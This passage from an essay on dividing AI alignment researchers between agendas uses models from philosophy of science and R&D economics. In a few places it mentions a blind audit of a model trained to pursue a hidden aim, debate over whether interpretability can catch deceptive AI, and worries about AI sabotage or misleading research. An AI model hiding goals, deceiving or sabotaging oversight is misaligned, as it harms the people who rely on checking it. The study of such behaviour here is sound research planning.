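Besides the shortage of raters, different people rated different areas, so the gap between control and debate may reflect who answered. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in each area. These people may favour their own subject, and because the replies were anonymous, nobody can check whether they did. All but one respondent considered at least one area both important and tractable, but this is less reassuring if they usually chose their own area.

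Asking about measurable progress within two years also favours evaluations over theory, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Neither statement covers whether an area's central assumption is true. A 5 for importance means strong agreement that the reduction in risk would be significant, so an area that would halve the risk and one that would cut it by a twentieth could get the same mark. Scannell and colleagues advise against such scales where assessors can give a number and a range instead. An estimate such as "a 20 percent chance of success, and I'd be surprised by less than 5 or more than 40" is easier to challenge than a mark on a scale, and easier to compare with the result later.

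Multiplying the two ratings also lowers the rank of work that is important but slow. Access control, which limits who can use a model and how, had one of the highest importance scores in the survey, 4.75, but ranked 44th because its tractability score was only 2.75. In Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a separate ranking for AI security, many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. A funder with more than $10 million or more than two years could reasonably ignore the combined score and start from the importance scores. The survey closed in March 2025, and by its publication that May, new concerns had already emerged about models that reason at length before answering.

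### Why informed people rank agendas differently

Survey respondents disagreed sharply on some points, which the averages don't show. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and their ratings varied so much that at least one must have given it the top mark and at least one the bottom. Respondents disagreed most about building AI with verifiable guarantees and agreed most about evaluation, detection and monitoring. This is probably because measuring a model's behaviour is useful on almost any view of the problem, while the value of a proposed solution depends on what the problem turns out to be.

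Three beliefs do much of the work: how hard alignment is, when powerful AI will arrive, and whether methods that work on present models will carry over to it. Imagine two assessors who agree that control has a 50 percent chance of producing a working method if its assumption holds, and agent foundations 10 percent. One expects powerful AI soon, in a form much like today's models, and thinks the problem is moderately hard. The other expects it later, in a very different form, and thinks the problem is very hard. With invented numbers, their estimates might look like this:

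| Assessor's view | Agenda | Assumption holds | Method works | Risk removed | In time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, familiar, moderately hard | Control | 70% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 5.6% |
| Soon, familiar, moderately hard | Agent foundations | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.15% |
| Later, unfamiliar, very hard | Control | 30% | 50% | 5% | 100% | 0.75% |
| Later, unfamiliar, very hard | Agent foundations | 60% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 2.1% |

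The two rank the agendas in opposite orders, though they don't disagree about anyone's talent. Someone unsure which of them is right should average the products, weighted by how likely each view is. On these numbers, agent foundations ranks first only if that person is at least 80 percent confident in the second view, because control leads by much more under the first view than agent foundations does under the second. Someone 50 to 80 percent confident in the second view would wrongly put agent foundations first if they ranked by the more plausible view alone.

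Real disputes have the same structure. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that deliberate sabotage by early powerful AI is a small part of the danger. Wentworth was more worried that such AI would produce alignment research that looks sound but isn't, and that people would rely on it when building a far more capable system. Someone who accepts this would lower the third estimate for control, however well its methods work.

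Interpretability researchers disagree about how reliably their methods will detect problems in models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. Weeks later Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. Both think the work is worth doing, but a funder who wants to use it as the main test for deception should decide which of them to believe before paying for it. Expectations about timing also matter. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, for example, has an 18-month horizon.

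When two advisers rank agendas differently, a funder can ask each for the four estimates and see which one differs most. If they disagree about an assumption that an experiment could test, running the experiment may be more useful than further argument. Results from either agenda are unlikely to settle a disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive.

### Early tests of an agenda

Once an agenda produces a method, researchers can test it on problems with known answers. Drug developers can check a test the same way, by running it on drugs whose effects in people they already know.

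In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams. The three teams that could study the model's internals and search its training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This showed that access matters, but not how much interpretability contributed. An audit meant to judge one agenda should give only some teams that agenda's tools. It should also include models with no planted flaw, to test how often the tools lead teams to report flaws that aren't there.

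The main weakness of such audits is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Stroke researchers had a similar problem with animal experiments. By 2007, as Scannell and colleagues recount, at least 883 drugs had shown some benefit in animals, and doctors had tried 97 of them on patients, with clear evidence of benefit for two. In studies of one failed drug, tirilazad, treatment typically began 10 minutes after the stroke in animals but 5 hours after it in the human trials. A flaw that researchers insert with brief extra training may differ just as much from one that develops over a model's entire training.

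Testing a method on held-out cases, which its developers have never seen, helps reveal whether it merely fits familiar examples. It doesn't show that the method will work on a kind of system that nobody has built. For decades researchers tested cancer drugs on fast-growing cells, and the drugs they found worked well against some fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but much less well against most others. The tests were informative only about cancers that resembled the cells. Similarly, if a lie detector works on small models that tell simple lies, that is evidence only about small models and simple lies. Whoever runs the test should write down in advance which systems and failures it is meant to represent.

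If outside teams adopt a method, it evidently works without its inventors and is worth the trouble of using. But teams also adopt methods because they are convenient, well documented or good for their products, and none of these qualities shows that a method would restrain a far more capable system. Agent foundations may have nothing for others to use for years, so its supporters could instead ask outside theorists to check whether its definitions hold up and whether they solve a problem those theorists already had. Without some substitute for adoption, funders will tend to favour whatever is easiest to test, as companies already do.

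No single test needs to be decisive. In Scannell and Bosley's model, each test multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad by the pass rate of good candidates divided by the pass rate of bad ones. Suppose one agenda in ten is good, and a blind audit passes 60 percent of good agendas and 20 percent of bad ones. An agenda that passes then has a 25 percent chance of being good. If it also passes a second test with the same error rates, the chance rises to 50 percent, provided the two tests' errors are independent. Two audits with similar planted flaws would mostly produce the same errors, so the second test should be of a different kind. Funders who record their estimates beforehand can also learn which assessors and tests to trust. If they have set a threshold in advance, they can also use the results to end work.

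## Decide how to split people between agendas

Sending every researcher to the top-ranked agenda is usually a mistake, even if the ranking is right. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) explains why with an example from eighteenth-century chemistry. Most chemists thought that burning materials give off a substance, phlogiston, while Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier was developing the theory that replaced it. Suppose the phlogiston theory had a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's had 0.49, until an experiment reversed the figures. If all chemists worked on the more probable theory, nobody would have worked on Lavoisier's before the experiment, and nobody would have worked on phlogiston once the news had spread. Each chemist's choice is defensible, but together they always neglect a theory with nearly an even chance of being right. Someone who could assign chemists to theories would have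 put some on each.

The two theories need not be so close. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists appeared to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which was later accepted. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if their choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

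Researchers can therefore be right to work on an agenda they don't believe in, as in the earlier example of the fourth researcher and debate. This choice makes sense only for a member of a community, because a person working alone would do better to pursue the more likely idea.

### A worked split

In Kitcher's simplest model, a community has two methods for solving one problem, and each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it. The numbers here are invented. Agenda A is the right approach with probability 0.6 and agenda B with probability 0.3. They are never both right, and there is a 10 percent chance that neither is. If *n* people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability 1 − exp(−*n*/50), which is 63 percent for 50 people and 86 percent for 100. With *a* people on A and *b* on B, the chance of success is therefore

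0.6 × (1 − exp(−*a*/50)) + 0.3 × (1 − exp(−*b*/50)).

Returns diminish as an agenda grows. The first person on A adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success, the hundredth adds only 0.16, and the first person on B adds 0.6. If all 100 people are on A, moving one of them to B gains more than it loses, and so does moving the next. The rule is to keep moving people to wherever they add more until the marginal returns are equal. Here that happens with about 67 people on A and 33 on B, where one more person would add 0.31 points to either.

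| People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 52% |
| 67 | 33 | 59% |
| 50 | 50 | 57% |
| 0 | 100 | 26% |

The two-to-one split between A and B matches their relative chances of being right only by coincidence. Kitcher's formula puts the best number of people for A at *N*/2 + 25 × ln(0.6/0.3), where *N* is the total. So A should have about 35 more people than B whenever the total is larger than that. With 30 people, all of them should work on A, since even the thirtieth adds more there (0.67 points) than the first would add on B. With 1,000 people, the best split is 517 and 483. A field should therefore split its people more evenly as it grows, even if nobody's opinion of the agendas has changed.

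Splitting people between the agendas matters more than the exact split. Any split between 50/50 and 85/15 comes within two percentage points of the best result, so it makes little difference whether A has 65 people or 70. A split also limits the damage if the estimates are wrong. If the probabilities are reversed, so that B's is 0.6 and A's is 0.3, the 67/33 split still succeeds 51 percent of the time, while putting everyone on A succeeds 26 percent of the time.

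An assessor who suspects such an error should allow for it in advance. If they are 80 percent confident in the original figures and think that otherwise the two are swapped, they should use the weighted averages, 0.54 for A and 0.36 for B. The best split of 100 people is then about 60 on A and 40 on B.

Kitcher also has a version for theories, in which working on both helps the community find out which is true. Suppose exactly one of two theories is true, theory 1 with probability *q*₁ and theory 2 with probability *q*₂. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false. If enough people work on each, the true theory overcomes its current problems with probability *p*, the false one never does, and the community gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, when the true theory succeeds. Splitting is better when *p* × *u*₂ is greater than (*q*₁ − *q*₂)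 × *u*₁. If *p* is 0.5 and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, the community should split when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but not when they are 0.7 and 0.3. Counting a loss for a false theory makes sense in alignment, because a wrong theory that everyone trusts could do more harm than having no theory. The assumption that a false theory never appears to succeed fits alignment much less well.

### How competition for credit can produce a split

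No one assigns scientists to theories, so Kitcher asked whether selfish motives could divide them well. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. A researcher then has a reason to leave a crowded agenda, because if a less crowded one succeeds, each person on it has a better chance of winning. In the worked example, people would stop switching when A had 91 people and B had 9. The chance of success would then be 55 percent, compared with 52 percent if everyone chose the likelier agenda and 59 percent under the best split a planner could choose. Kitcher shows that prize-seekers can come much closer to the best split when a few people are enough to give each method most of its chance of success.

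Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied similar reasoning to scientists' custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens argues that this custom suits problems where a second success adds little, since society needs only one proof or one vaccine. Some researchers still choose projects that are less likely to succeed, because they have fewer rivals there. But more of them choose the project most likely to succeed than would under a scheme that rewarded every project for its expected contribution, and this is efficient if only the first success counts.

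The argument assumes that the first success is real. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that journals give credit for being first before anyone has repeated the work. When psychologists repeated published experiments, only about 39 percent gave the same result. The biotechnology company Amgen reproduced 11 percent of 53 landmark cancer studies, and other researchers had cited the studies that failed about as often as those that held up. The objection is stronger in alignment, where no final test exists to expose a method that does not work. A second team that checks whether a published method for detecting deception works may add more than a first team on something new, so anyone dividing people between agendas should assign some of them to checking.

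People who control rewards can use them to influence what researchers work on. Kleinberg and Oren's *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* shows that a community can become more productive when some questions earn more credit than they deserve. But a funder who wants a 67/33 split can get it more reliably by paying for 33 posts on B than by hoping that ambitious researchers will choose B.

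### When agendas need a minimum number of people

The equal-returns rule finds the best split only if each new person adds less than the one before. Suppose instead that an agenda achieves nothing with fewer than 70 people, and follows the same formula as before from 70 upwards. The 67/33 split now achieves nothing. A 70/30 split gives a 45 percent chance of success, because the 30 people on B are wasted, and putting all 100 on A gives 52 percent, so the field should put everyone on A. With 140 people, two teams of 70 would have a 68 percent chance of success, compared with 56 percent for one team of 140. Moving people from A to B one at a time would not reveal this, because the first 69 to move would achieve nothing on B.

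A less strict need for critical mass can favor splitting people between agendas instead. Kitcher also considers agendas on which the first few people add little, the next add a lot, and the last add little again. If each agenda needs 70 people to reach its full potential, and the field has 100, the best split is about 60/40. It succeeds 75 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if everyone works on A. (This curve rises faster than the one in the table, so the percentages are not comparable.) A planner therefore needs to know how much a half-staffed agenda can achieve, not just that a fully staffed one works better.

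Competition for credit works badly when agendas need critical mass. Suppose 20 people are enough for an agenda to reach its full potential, and all 100 researchers are on A. Each has a 0.6 percent chance of winning the prize. Anyone who moved to B alone would have a 0.2 percent chance, so nobody moves, although a full team on B would raise the community's chance of success from 60 to 90 percent. If four people moved together, each would have a 0.8 percent chance, and others would then have a reason to follow. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads can help by taking their staff with them when they change direction. A grant for a whole team can have the same effect, whereas four separate fellowships might leave each fellow waiting for the others to move.

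### When agendas overlap or depend on each other

In the worked example, the agendas were never both right, which makes a second agenda as useful as it can be. Suppose A has a 0.4 chance of success and B has a 0.2 chance. B then adds 20 points if they never succeed together, 12 if they are independent, and none if B works only where A does. A second agenda's value depends on the chance that it succeeds and the first one fails, which can be much lower than its overall chance of success. If B turned out to overlap with A so much that it added only 5 points, an agenda with a 10 percent chance of success that never coincided with A's would be a better companion for A, because it would add 10.

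If a safe system needs agendas A and B to both succeed, multiplying their chances of success gives the chance that both do, and the weaker agenda deserves attention first. If their chances are 40 and 20 percent, the chance that both succeed is 8 percent. Raising the weaker by 10 points brings that to 12 percent, while raising the stronger by 10 points brings it only to 10 percent. This assumes that a 10-point gain takes the same amount of work on either agenda. If it takes three times as much work on the weaker one, the stronger should get the next researcher.

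Whether a safe system needs one method or both also affects how many people a slow agenda should get. Suppose B now needs twice as many people as A to reach the same chance of success, given that it is the right approach. If either method would be enough, as in the first example, B's share of 100 people falls from 33 to about 20, since people achieve more on A. But if both approaches are sound and a safe system needs both, B should get about 55, because it would otherwise hold up the whole system. Two funders who agree on how slow agent foundations is could therefore draw opposite conclusions about how many people it should have. They should first settle whether they see it as an alternative to other agendas or as something those agendas will need.

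### Criticism of the models

Critics have found serious faults in these models, mostly in the claim that scientists will find a good split by themselves. Kitcher and Strevens assume that each scientist knows what everyone else is working on and how every project's chance of success depends on its staff. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens without that knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. They placed the scientists on a map where distance represented how closely people communicate, and each scientist could see only colleagues within a certain distance.

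When everyone could see everyone, the simulation reproduced the earlier results. As the range of vision shrank, people moved to the easier project. At about half the full range, most of them were working on it, though the best split would have put most on the harder one. Below about 30 percent of the range, nobody worked on the harder project. A scientist who sees few colleagues underestimates how many people are working on each project, and when both seem to have few people, the easier one looks more rewarding. Giving all the credit to whoever succeeds first made the crowding worse.

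Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were, while keeping their average opinion correct. Between 1 and 7 percent of them ended up on the wrong project, and nearly 12 percent did when the two projects differed more. With only 50 scientists, about 17 percent ended up on the wrong project, this time the harder one. These percentages should not be applied to real fields, because the formula behind the simulation, as printed, gives a project with no staff half of its maximum chance of success. The direction of the errors is more informative, because its explanation does not depend on that formula.

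Alignment researchers resemble the scientists with limited vision because nobody has a full count of the field. They are therefore unlikely to reach a good split through individual choices, even if they all try to. But the same evidence is also a reason to count, since a planner with a rough count would avoid the worst of these errors.

Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a figure such as 0.6 means. The phlogiston theory never had any chance of explaining combustion, and no experiment could reveal a 25 percent probability in it. They conclude that such numbers can only be bets. The arithmetic still holds, because people who must choose have to bet on something. But two planners can reach different splits without either having made a mistake, so they should publish their bets along with their decisions.

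A separate dispute is whether a community benefits from having different types of researcher. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented possible research approaches as places on a map with two hills, where height stood for scientific importance. The simulated scientists included followers, who preferred approaches that others had tried, and mavericks, who avoided them. In the simulations, a few mavericks appeared to make the followers much more productive.

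Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson found errors in the code, which they report in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). Because of one wrong symbol (≥ instead of >), most followers stepped back and forth between two squares for ever, so almost any addition would have improved the group. After the error was corrected, 100 followers explored 23 percent of the important area on their own and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks found things themselves but did not help the followers. Groups in which everyone stayed near their neighbours without copying them often did better than either type. On more rugged maps, whether it helped to learn from others depended on features of the terrain that real researchers cannot know.

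This criticism does not undermine Kitcher's argument. Alexander and colleagues distinguish people working on different projects from people choosing projects in different ways, both of which the phrase "division of cognitive labor" can cover. Kitcher and Strevens were concerned only with the first, and in their models everyone chooses in the same way. Alexander and colleagues do not deny that different ways of choosing might help. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built another model of this kind in which a mixture of people who choose differently does help, with one restriction. For now, a funder has better reasons to staff different agendas than to recruit people for their contrarian temperament.

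Muldoon and Weisberg still think that a scientific community is often right to hedge by pursuing several approaches. The equal-returns rule also survives the criticism, because it does not depend on ambition, credit or what researchers can see. It does require diminishing returns, someone with a rough idea of the numbers, and a given list of agendas. Weisberg (2010) points out in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* that the exact results hold for a fixed set of projects, but the list of alignment agendas changes quickly. A planner who assigns everyone to today's agendas will have nobody free to find the next one.

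### Cover assumptions, not topics

A list of topics is a poor guide to how varied a portfolio is, because ten projects on ten topics may all depend on future AI resembling today's language models. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Krakovna judges a line of work by whether it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna's most important example is how similar future systems will be to present ones. Researchers who expect close similarity tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who don't tend to work from first principles or look for safer designs. Other assumptions concern whether to specify what an AI should value or have it learn this from people, and whether a system built from many limited parts is easier to keep safe than a single unified agent.

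Krakovna defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. The institute has since stopped doing technical research, and agent foundations is the nearest surviving agenda. Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions has aged less well. It includes unpopular algorithms for training agents, which mattered more in 2017, before it was clear that language models would become the main route to powerful AI.

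To apply the idea, a funder can list the assumptions that would matter most if they were false, and mark which agendas would fail with each. The funder can start from Dung and Mai's comparison of seven techniques against seven conditions, and should then look for an assumption whose failure would defeat every agenda in the portfolio.

Krakovna's criterion also needs an estimate of how likely each assumption is. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that future AI will resemble today's. Three agendas each have an independent 20 percent chance of success if it does, and no chance if it doesn't. A fourth agenda of the same kind would add 7.2 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds. An agenda with a 20 percent chance that works only if future AI is *different* would add 6, so the funder should add the fourth similar agenda first. A fifth would add only 5.7 points, so the agenda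 based on the neglected assumption should come next. Covering every assumption straight away would assign too many researchers to the unlikely ones, and unusual premises alone are not a good reason to staff an agenda.

### Does alignment have diminishing returns?

In the worked example, splitting 100 people between agendas raises the chance of success from 52 to 59 percent, and this result does not depend on any dislike of risk. Some researchers reject the comparison with an investment portfolio, which is a fair criticism of the metaphor. Investors spread their money to avoid large losses and accept a lower average return in exchange, but people trying to prevent a catastrophe have no reason to accept a lower chance of preventing it for the sake of variety.

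A more serious version of the objection is that alignment research may have *increasing* returns. Research is hard without colleagues in the same area, so a second and third person may each add more than the first. A method might also be useless until it is mature. For example, an interpretability tool that finds 60 percent of a model's hidden aims would not make the model safe to rely on if it missed the dangerous ones. If it takes most of the field's researchers to bring one method to maturity, everyone should work on whichever agenda best fits the AI that companies are likely to build.

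Slow progress would also favor putting everyone on one agenda, even without a threshold. In the worked example, an agenda reached 63 percent of its potential with 50 people. If reaching that level took 1,000 people instead, the best split would give A about 690 more people than B, so a field of 600 should put everyone on A.

Nobody has measured these curves for alignment, and their shape probably differs between a team and a whole agenda. Increasing returns seem likely for the first few people in a team, who need colleagues to criticise their work and share code. They seem much less likely for the hundredth person on an agenda that already has several teams, unless the method is all or nothing. With between 600 and 1,200 people, the field can staff many teams of ten, but not two agendas that need 700 people each.

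For most decisions, this suggests setting a minimum team size and then spreading teams across agendas. A funder with 12 posts who thinks a viable team needs four people should support at most three agendas, and two may be a reasonable choice. Funding one post on each of 12 agendas would look diverse but might achieve almost nothing. The 8 people in agent foundations are also spread more thinly than their total suggests, because they work in groups of five, two and one. Paying for the smaller groups to work alongside the largest might help more than adding a ninth person somewhere else.

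Those who favour concentration should say where the threshold is and explain what happens just below it. A method is not all or nothing if half of it would already let developers catch some dangerous models. Evaluations and control fit that description fairly well because each improvement catches more failures, while a mathematical theory of agency fits it less well.

### Dividing people between worldviews

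Funders who disagree about the basic facts, or are unsure of them, sometimes divide their resources between worldviews before choosing projects within each. Coefficient Giving calls this worldview diversification and applies it mainly to large choices between causes, where the worldviews differ over how much weight, if any, to give the welfare of people alive today, animals and future generations. Someone unsure which of these values are right has no common unit for averaging them, which is a reason to give each worldview its own budget.

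Most disputes between alignment agendas concern facts, such as when powerful AI will arrive and what it will be like. Those can be averaged, and averaging gives a different answer from a budget for each view. Take the earlier assessors' estimates for control and agent foundations, and a funder who gives 60 percent to the view that powerful AI will come soon in a familiar form and 40 percent to the view that it will come later in an unfamiliar one. On average, control would remove 3.66 percent of the total risk at its full potential, and agent foundations 0.93 percent. If both respond to extra people as in the worked example, and their benefits simply add up, the results for 100 people are:

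| How the funder divides 100 people | Control | Agent foundations | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal returns | 84 | 16 | 3.23% |
| Everyone on the better agenda | 100 | 0 | 3.16% |
| In proportion to belief in each worldview | 60 | 40 | 3.07% |

Dividing people in proportion to belief does slightly worse here than ignoring agent foundations altogether, because it gives 40 people to a worldview that would gain less from them, even by its proponents' estimates. A funder may still have reasons to accept this small loss. The estimates come from different people, and without fixed shares, an agenda whose assessor habitually gives high numbers would get most of the budget. Fixed shares also let research leads hire people for several years without having to justify their share again each year. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee each plausible worldview enough for one viable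 team and allocate everyone else by marginal return.

### The field, a funder and a researcher

All these splits describe the whole field, so a funder who supports a small part of it should not divide its own grants in the same proportions. Suppose 90 people are on agenda A and 10 on B, and a funder can pay for 10 more. Putting 7 on A and 3 on B, the ideal proportions, raises the chance of success by 2.7 percentage points, while putting all 10 on B raises it by 4.5. A funder whose grants all go to one neglected agenda may therefore add more to the field's variety than one who supports a little of everything.

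That advice depends on what the others do next. If several funders notice the same gap and fill it without telling each other, B could end up with too many people, so it helps to announce large commitments early. A funder that pays for most of the work outside the companies can't treat everyone else's choices as fixed, because they largely follow from its own. It should plan as if the whole portfolio were its responsibility. An AI company also has to think more broadly than a small funder, because if its models need both good training methods and good monitoring, it must have people who can apply both to those models, however many experts work elsewhere.

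A researcher choosing between agendas should compare how much they would add to each, which depends on their skill as well as on crowding. Kitcher's model leaves out differences in talent, but they are easy to add. With 90 people on A and 10 on B, a typical newcomer adds about two and a half times as much on B as on A. Someone equally good at both should therefore join B, but someone who would be four times as productive on A should join A. Years of experience with one agenda's methods can easily create a difference of that size, so newcomers usually give up the least productivity by joining a neglected agenda, though they also most need a mentor there.

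## Decide which agendas to try first and which at the same time

The best split of researchers depends on estimates that they can improve by starting work. Trying an agenda therefore has option value on top of its expected result, but only if what they learn could change who works on what.

Structural biology offers a rough measure of this extra value. Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore?*, studied large laboratories that worked out the shapes of proteins between 2000 and 2015 under a $1.3 billion NIH programme. About 98 percent of their trials failed. The laboratories tried 71 percent of the proteins only once and fewer than 4 percent more than ten times, which suggests that they sampled widely to find promising ones. Zhuo modelled their choices and estimated by simulation that, without exploration, their output would have been 51 percent lower and their citations 57 percent lower. Alignment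 probably has less to gain from exploring, because these laboratories had hundreds of thousands of projects to learn from and a clear result each time.

### Weitzman's rule for the order of trials

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, asked in what order to try projects when each trial costs something and only the best result will be of use. Suppose a project costs *c* and pays *R* with probability *p*, and otherwise pays nothing. Its reservation price is

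*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

A project's *z* is the result someone would already need to have for trying the project to just break even. A success would then improve their position by *R* − *z*, and that improvement times the probability of success equals the cost of the trial. Weitzman proved that the best plan is to try projects in descending order of *z* and stop when the best result so far exceeds the *z* of every remaining project.

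| Project | Cost | Payoff | Chance of success | Value alone | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 400 | 10% | 20 | 200 |

B should come first, even though A is worth more by itself. In either order, the best result is worth 85 on average, from a 10 percent chance of 400 and a 45 percent chance that B fails and A yields 100. The orders differ only in cost. Someone who starts with B stops if it succeeds, so they try A only 90 percent of the time. They spend 38 on average, leaving a net value of 47. Someone who starts with A always goes on to try B, because even a result of 100 is below B's *z* of 200. They always spend 40, leaving a net value of 45.

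Weitzman concludes that long shots with high payoffs are prime candidates for early trials, even if they are unlikely to provide the final answer. When every success is worth the same, his rule reduces to starting with the agenda that has the highest chance of success per year of work. An alignment agenda with a 10 percent chance of success that needs 2 years of one person's work would then come before one with a 40 percent chance that needs 20. A long shot that needs as much work as a safer agenda should go first only if it would solve much more of the problem.

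### Projects that reveal themselves in stages

In Weitzman's model, people pay once to learn everything about a project. In most research, they learn a project's prospects gradually, and the mathematician John Gittins found a more general rule that covers this case. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains that a project's index is the size of the sure reward that would be as attractive as the uncertain project. The index accounts for the option to abandon the project after any stage. The rule is to always work on the project with the highest index and recalculate its index after each result.

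Suppose project B could begin with a pilot study that costs 5. The pilot goes well 20 percent of the time, and the full project then costs 20 and pays 400 half the time. If the pilot goes badly, B never pays. B's overall chance of success is still 10 percent. With a sure reward *g* in hand, the pilot just breaks even when

5 = 0.2 × (0.5 × (400 − *g*) − 20),

which makes *g* 310. The pilot has raised B's index from 200 to 310. It also raises the value of having both A and B to choose from, from 47 to 58, because four times out of five it saves the cost of the full project. If two agendas have the same cost and the same prospects, researchers should start with the one that can fail early and cheaply.

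### Where these rules fail in alignment

Both rules assume that trying one project reveals nothing about the others. Alignment agendas share assumptions, so a result in one often changes the prospects of several. Suppose three agendas rest on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. Each costs 20 and, if the assumption is true, pays 100 with probability 0.4. Each has a *z* of 0, so by Weitzman's rule none of them is worth more than it costs. But if researchers could first test the assumption at a cost of 2, the three agendas together would be worth about 18, because researchers could drop them all after a bad result and try them in turn after a good one. Weitzman thought it plausible that projects closely related to others should come earlier for this reason, but found no simple rule for them. *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995) also notes that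 Gittins's original framework leaves out the influence that real research tasks have on one another.

A deadline can reverse the order. If there is time for only one trial, A is the better choice in the first example, since it is worth 30 and B is worth 20. Weitzman expected a binding time limit to push people towards less risky projects in general. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive before a second attempt is possible should therefore give up most of their preference for long shots.

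The rules also assume that a paused project stays unchanged until someone returns to it, but researchers take other jobs and code goes out of date. In the first example, starting with B rather than A gains only 2, so a team already set up to work on A should try A first if each change of project costs more than about 2.2. That threshold is about a tenth of the cost of a trial, and moving a research group to a new agenda could easily cost more.

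Weitzman's model also assumes that nobody benefits from a project until the search ends. Weitzman recognised that a cheap, low-risk project might deserve to go first if it brought modest benefits in the meantime. AI control is a good example, because better monitoring helps with models that companies already use, even if it would not restrain much more capable ones. Another assumption is that nobody can adopt an option without testing it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that dropping this assumption may change both the order of trials and the stopping point. AI companies can adopt safety methods without testing them, so a trial of a method they are about to adopt can be valuable even if it only reveals problems.

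Weitzman presented the rule as a rough planning guide and a way to screen projects, and it is useful for that in alignment too. A funder can rank agendas by *z*, then move up those that test a shared assumption or would help soon. The rule can't show when to try several agendas at once.

### When to run agendas in parallel

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) studied how the US Air Force developed weapons, and found the case for parallel work clearest when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the complete system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40 percent chance of turning out well. Finishing the aircraft takes another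 $50 million and 20 months from a good prototype, or $100 million and 50 months from a bad one. The Air Force finishes only one design, and picks a good one if it can.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
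| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. Scherer added the last row, an option Nelson left out, which is the cheapest plan and the slowest. Building three at once costs $10.4 million more and saves about 19 months, so it is worth doing if a month is worth more than about $540,000. Nelson assumed $1 million a month, which makes three at once the best plan in the table.

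Scherer later calculated how to schedule a longer search. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the goal is a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six periods, the cheapest plan is to make 6 attempts in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping after a success. Starting small saves money whenever an early attempt works. The case for working in sequence is stronger if researchers also learn from finished projects how to improve later ones.

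Nelson's conditions fit the early stages of alignment agendas fairly well. Six pilots, each with two people for six months, would take six person-years, a fifth of what a ten-person agenda uses in three years. But the Air Force could buy another prototype with money, whereas each extra alignment pilot takes up one of the field's few supervisors. Parallel work is therefore best for pilots, with fewer agendas continuing at full size.

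### Making material for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the classic example of parallel research. In May 1942 its leaders had five possible ways to produce material for a bomb, and Scherer reports that they expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of those leaders, wrote that month that all five looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might make some take six months or a year longer than others. He warned that dropping two or three of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Keeping all five meant planning to spend about $500 million instead of $100 million to avoid losing up to a year.

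Conant was right to distrust early rankings. In December 1941, centrifuges were one of the two methods that looked best for separating the type of uranium needed for a bomb. They proved unworkable at the time, and the project cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942. Decades later, as Scherer notes, they became the method poorer countries preferred.

Running methods in parallel did not prevent a crisis in the Manhattan Project. By the spring of 1944, none of its ways of separating uranium was working well enough (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). Plutonium, the project's other bomb material, turned out to be unsuitable for the simpler of the two bomb designs. The leaders solved the uranium problem by combining methods they had treated as rivals. They added thermal diffusion, which they had earlier rejected as less promising,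 and gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of a small Navy plant. The slightly enriched uranium from these copies went to a second plant, whose output went to a third.

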